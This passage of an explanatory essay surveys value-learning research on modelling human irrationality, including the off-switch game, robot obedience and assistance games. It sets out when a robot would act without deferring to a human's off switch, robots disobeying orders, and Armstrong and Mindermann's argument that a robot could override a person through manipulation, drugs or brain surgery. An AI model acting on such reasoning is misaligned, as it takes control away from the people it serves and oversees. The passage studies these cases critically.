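Armstrong's remedy is to add many modest assumptions about preferences, such as that they change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. People would have to supply these assumptions explicitly, and he doesn't know how many it would take. In his optimistic scenario, a machine can work out the rest from a few. In his pessimistic one, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that a machine couldn't separate them even with extensive examples.

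The main reason for optimism is that people agree about what counts as a mistake. Almost everyone calls it a bias when someone offers more for chocolates after thinking of a high number, and a preference when she offers more because the chocolates taste better. In both cases one detail changes the price she offers, so behaviour alone does not explain the different judgements.

In *Anchoring vs Taste*, Armstrong proposes that the taste of nuts is a preference and an irrelevant number a bias because the taste reaches a person's valuation through an internal module that the number bypasses. He then describes a non-human agent that behaves the same way but has the opposite wiring, so that the number would be a preference and the taste a bias.

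People agree less about what counts as an error in the cases where a robot would most need them to. If a buyer offers less because the seller is rude, some people would call that a bias and others a reasonable response. The robot could ask her, but her answer is also behaviour it has to interpret, and people sometimes have good reasons to lie, as poker players do. Shah suggests in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* that a robot could assume that people's words and actions mostly point to the same preferences. It would still need a rule for when they conflict, such as when someone says she wants to file her taxes early but never does.

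### Giving up the single reward function

Assistance games keep the robot uncertain about the reward, but Shah argues in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* that this uncertainty does not solve the problem of choosing what to assume about human error. Once the robot has learned everything it can, it maximises the average of the reward functions it still considers possible, as the robot in the office-supply game does with θ. That average is itself a single reward function, and it will be wrong if the robot's assumption about human error was wrong.

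Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether there is a single correct reward function to find. A reward function puts everything a person cares about on one scale, so she must either prefer one of any two options or value them equally. Someone choosing between a better job and living near her parents may do neither. Her preferences may also depend on context, and she may form them only when she has to decide, by weighing reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would limit reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. For other purposes, they suggest models that allow several values or a range of values for each option.

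They also propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of aiming to satisfy a person's preferences. The people affected should negotiate these standards. The robot would then not have to work out everything its user wants. Shah has moved in a similar direction, although he still values assistance games. He described them to Filan as a "nice crisp formalisation of what it means to be helpful", because they reward a machine for asking questions when the answers become relevant.

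A machine with the new goal must still interpret people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem as a reason why a machine can't learn people's biases without some constraint on what those biases might be. They favour resource rationality, the assumption that people make good use of limited time and mental capacity. This constraint would rule out the anti-rational planner and explain many known biases as sensible shortcuts. But whether a shortcut is sensible depends on what the person is trying to achieve, so resource rationality is another normative assumption, though probably a better one than random error.

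Standards for assistants leave similar questions open. A good assistant would presumably remind the late tax filer in January and let her decide when to start. If she tells it to stop, it has to judge whether she means it or is putting off a dull task again.

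## Checking what a wrong model of the person costs

Each of these proposals gives the robot a model of how people err, and that model will always be at least slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred preferences. They then looked for conditions under which small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred preferences, which would let designers make steady progress by improving the model.

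### From model error to reward error

Their worst case involves a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ determines whether she likes low or high numbers. The robot assumes she is Boltzmann-rational, which is true except when θ is almost 0. She then likes low numbers but wildly overvalues a tiny range next to 1. Suppose the range is a trillionth wide and her bias makes each number in it a billion times likelier. She still picks from it less than once in a thousand choices, so the robot's model of her is almost perfect. But if the one choice the robot sees falls in that range, it concludes that θ is about 1.

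Suppose the available actions form a continuous range. Hong and colleagues prove that, for any set of observations and however close the robot's model is to a person's real behaviour, the squared error in the inferred reward can exceed half of the largest possible value. Their example is contrived, because the person's bias has to affect exactly the actions the robot happens to observe.

The error that a wrong model of the person causes in the inferred reward is bounded under a condition called strong log-concavity. For every action, the logarithm of its probability, plotted against the reward parameter θ, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount c. The curve can then have only one peak, so an action that becomes less likely as θ rises can't become more likely again as θ rises further. If both the person and the robot's model of her meet this condition, the expected squared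 error in the reward is at most 2/c times the error in the model. Because the bound is on the squared error, reducing the model's error to a hundredth reduces the bound on the reward error to a tenth.

Ordinary behaviour can violate the condition. In Hong and colleagues' example of a small grid, going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The bound also depends on the model's error at the person's true reward, which the robot can't observe. For example, the contrary office worker always makes what she likes less. A robot that models her as a maximiser can predict her choices perfectly by assigning her the wrong θ. At her real θ its model is completely wrong, so the bound allows a large error, but the robot couldn't detect this from its record of predictions. Hong and colleagues set aside a related problem by assuming that the true model of the person would identify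 her reward uniquely.

Their experiments used more natural biases. On small grids, simulated people could stop at a nearby reward of 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal worth 3. Some underestimated the 30% chance that a move would not go as intended, and others cared too little about later rewards. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the model of the person.

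Ten real people then played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft, and the robot had to infer where the landing pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a pad off to one side. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and gave the robot a series of models that mixed this imitation with near-optimal play, the standard assumption. The more imitation a model contained, the more accurately the robot located the pad. This is encouraging, but adding imitation brought the model closer to how the players actually behaved, and a designer who adds a plausible new bias can't be sure of doing that.

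### Biases that reveal more than rationality does

A robot that does know a person's bias can sometimes learn more from her than from someone who makes no mistakes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) illustrate this in *Human irrationality* with a simulated driver merging between two cars. A driver who plans far ahead merges the same way whether or not she cares much about speed. A short-sighted driver reveals her preference, because she tries to overtake the car in front by going off the road if she cares a lot about speed and merges normally if she cares less.

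The robot considered four reward functions, and identifying the right one took 1.386 nats of information. The robot gained 0.004 nats from watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead and 0.696 nats from watching one who planned three steps ahead. The larger gain is about as much as it would get from ruling out two of the four reward functions.

Random errors can be informative too. Suppose one woman values A 1 point more than B, and another values it 3 points more. If they are rational, both always choose A. If they are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the first chooses A about 73% of the time and the second about 95%, so the frequency of their mistakes reveals how strongly they prefer A. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour reveals it completely.

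They also simulated eight kinds of irrationality in randomly generated problems. Given enough observations, some degree of each bias led to better inference than rationality did, except for a distorted sense of gains and losses. These comparisons used the most informative degree of each bias, so they don't show that people's actual biases help on balance.

The benefit also disappears if the robot ignores the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the robot treat biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its beliefs sometimes ended up worse than its prior. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The robot infers that she values the nearby reward nearly as much as the distant one, or more. Robots that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong degree usually did better than robots that assumed random noise.

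All the people in this study were simulated, because scoring a robot's inferences about real people would require knowing what those people want. To learn that, the researchers would already need a correct account of how people err, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes.

### Fitting the level of noise

An easier correction is to keep Boltzmann rationality and estimate β, the person's level of rationality, from data. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) estimates β from the person's feedback on tasks whose rewards the robot already knows. It then compares a robot that uses the fitted β with one that uses a default of 1 and one that has a perfect model of the person's bias.

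When the simulated people were short-sighted, or judged an experience by its most intense moment, a robot that learned from their demonstrations with the fitted β had lower regret than one that used the default. When they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen, fitting β made no real difference. The robot with the perfect model of the person often did much better than either of these robots.

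Optimism is hard to correct because the best-fitting β changes from one reward function to the next, so a value learned on the calibration tasks doesn't carry over. For extreme optimists, no combination of β and reward function came close to matching the behaviour. Boltzmann rationality fits extremely short-sighted behaviour well, but it does so about equally well for every reward function, so the robot can't infer which one is right.

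Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who can't estimate β to guess low. Suppose a person chooses between two options and mistakenly takes the one worth 1 point less to her. If the robot assumes β = 1, it calculates that she would make this choice 27% of the time under her true reward. If it assumes β = 5, the figure is 0.7%, and the robot nearly rules out her true reward. A low guess does less harm because it only leaves the robot less certain than it could be.

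The study also tested seven real people, who found demonstrations difficult because the controls were slippery, but could easily say which of two routes was better. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations and did not worsen what it learned from comparisons. It helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. The study assumed that participants adopted the rewards they were told to pursue, which is more plausible for coloured squares on a grid than for things they care about.

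### When to leave the off switch alone

A wrong model of the person affects both what the robot learns and whether it accepts correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot's action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and being switched off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the robot defers, the human misjudges the action with probability e. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e.

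| Chance she judges wrongly (e) | Value of deferring | Value of acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Defer |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Defer |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Either |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Act |

The robot defers only when e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot should defer if and only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 90% sure the action is good will defer only to someone who errs less than 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

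Suppose the robot is wrong about her value of e. If it believes e is 0.5 when e is really 0.1, the robot acts and gets 0.2 instead of 0.5, a loss of 0.3. The opposite mistake loses only 0.1 here, because a robot that believes e is 0.1 when e is really 0.5 defers and gets 0.1 instead of 0.2.

The robot's confidence about what the person wants matters as much as its estimate of her rationality, and a bad model of her can distort both. If the robot overestimated her rationality while learning what she wants, it may be far too sure of its conclusions and so have little reason to ask her. Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the robot's uncertainty in a version of the game where it first received a noisy hint of the human's preference. The human did best when the robot's uncertainty matched what the hint justified. More uncertainty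 than that made the robot more willing to defer but less useful.

### Obedience and its price

In the off-switch game, the robot's beliefs about the action are given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that has to form its beliefs from the orders it receives. At each step a human orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does what it thinks she would prefer. If its model of her is correct and she sometimes gives bad orders, it can do better than a robot that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

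The advantage depends on the robot's model of the person. Milli and colleagues prove that when the human is Boltzmann-rational, misjudging how noisy her choices are does some robots no harm. If a robot uses the preferences that make her orders most probable, a wrong noise level only multiplies all its estimates by the same factor, which doesn't change the best action. A robot that combines her orders with prior beliefs can choose a worse action, because the noise level determines how far the orders shift those beliefs.

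Leaving out something the person cares about is more dangerous than including something irrelevant. Suppose a woman orders expensive coffee for its taste, but the robot's model of her preferences includes only price and speed. Her order looks like a mistake, so the robot buys the cheap coffee. In the paper's simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary, but eventually did as well as possible.

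Milli and colleagues therefore recommend rich models and a trial period. During the trial, the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one. If the model often fails, the robot keeps obeying. The trial improved results for robots with missing features and did not worsen them for the others. The check would not catch someone like the contrary office worker.

In an appendix to the NeurIPS paper, Armstrong and Mindermann extend the case against blind obedience. If a robot serves an irrational person better by ignoring her bad orders, it may serve her better still by taking over her decisions. They imagine a robot that can either leave a person alone or override her, through manipulation, drugs or brain surgery, so that she perfectly pursues a reward function the robot chooses. If she is irrational, making her pursue her own reward function perfectly always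 increases the reward. In the off-switch example, a robot that could correct her judgement would raise the value of deferring from 0.6 − e to 0.6.

Even a rational person may not be safe from having her preferences overridden. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 10 by her present reward function. The robot could instead make her crave something very easy to supply, which would be worth 9.5 by her old reward function and 100 by the new one. If the robot assigns even a 1% probability to the new craving being what she truly wants, the expected value of overriding her is 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10.4, which is more than the 10 from leaving her alone.

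This argument assumes that the robot has the power to change people and that the reward function gives no weight to being left alone. Most people would object strongly to being changed in this way, and a reward function that captured the objection could make overriding them a bad choice. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model has no concept of self-determination. They measure overriding by how badly a person's resulting behaviour serves her reward function, so even failing to make her perfectly rational would count as overriding. To account for her objection, though, the robot would have to infer from her behaviour how much she values her independence, using the same imperfect model it uses for everything else.

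### What recent assistance games assume

Work on assistance games in 2025 and 2026 has produced much better algorithms, but most of it still assumes that the human behaves in a way that suits the algorithm. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the human runs her own learning algorithm, which calculates what a central planner would have both players do, and then plays her part. The robot also sees the reward after every round, so it doesn't have to rely on interpreting her actions. If both players follow their algorithms, over many rounds they can earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption about computational complexity.

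*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* assumes a Boltzmann-rational human who chooses her actions partly to teach the robot. It leaves clearly bad actions out of the analysis, but it shows what a robot can lose by assuming she isn't teaching. In its example, a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. Her next block must go at the side for shape A, but could go at the side or on top for shape B. She wants A, so she puts her block at the side.

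A robot that assumes the person is an expert working alone expects her to choose the side block for certain if she wants A, and half the time if she wants B. If the robot's prior probability for A was 0.2, her choice raises it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, so the robot still builds B. Nothing she can do will stop it, and assuming that she is more rational doesn't help. A robot that expects her to teach interprets the side block as a request for A.

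Two other papers on the off switch, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), let the robot learn a person's preferences from her choices and assume that her rationality is limited. They prove that such a robot will stay under her supervision only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty. In the earlier example, a robot that ignores its uncertainty and uses only the action's average value of 0.2 values deferring at 0.2(1 − e), which is less than 0.2 whenever she can err at all, so it acts without deferring. Uncertainty isn't sufficient, though, since the robot in the table is uncertain and still acts when e is above 0.4.

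Benavoli and colleagues add that the way designers ask questions can make people look irrational. Someone who can't rank a better job against living near her parents, but has to pick one, may answer differently on different days. A robot that assumes she has a complete ranking will interpret the inconsistency as error. The researchers propose letting people say that two options are incomparable.

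*AssistanceZero*, by Laidlaw and colleagues, went furthest in testing with real users. They trained an assistant to help people build structures in the video game Minecraft, using a human model that combines imitation of recorded players with planning towards a goal. In a user study, participants needed fewer actions to finish when the assistant helped. This is good evidence that a model based partly on human data can work for a concrete task. However, people placing blocks rarely act against their own wishes, as a late tax filer does.

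### Language models as models of people

Language models are trained on large records of how people behave and explain themselves, so they might supply the missing model of human error. To test this, Liu and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to simulate and predict people's choices, and compared the answers with a large set of real human decisions in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024). In the models' answers, people chose the option with the highest average payoff more often than they really do.

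The researchers also compared what the models and people infer about someone from her choices, and found that the inferences agreed closely. People, too, tend to assume that others are rational when interpreting their actions. The models had apparently learned how people think about each other better than how people act. A robot that relied on them would make roughly the same inferences as a human observer, including the mistaken ones.

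Newer models may well predict human error better than those old ones do, but the theorem and Shah and colleagues' experiment with learned planners both show that better prediction alone won't fill the gap.

Language models may also be more useful because their training data includes people's judgements about behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. A robot could ask one whether filing taxes on the last night every year is a mistake or a preference. The answer would draw on what people have written about procrastination, and therefore on their normative assumptions. But it would still be a judgement about people in general, and this woman might work best under pressure.
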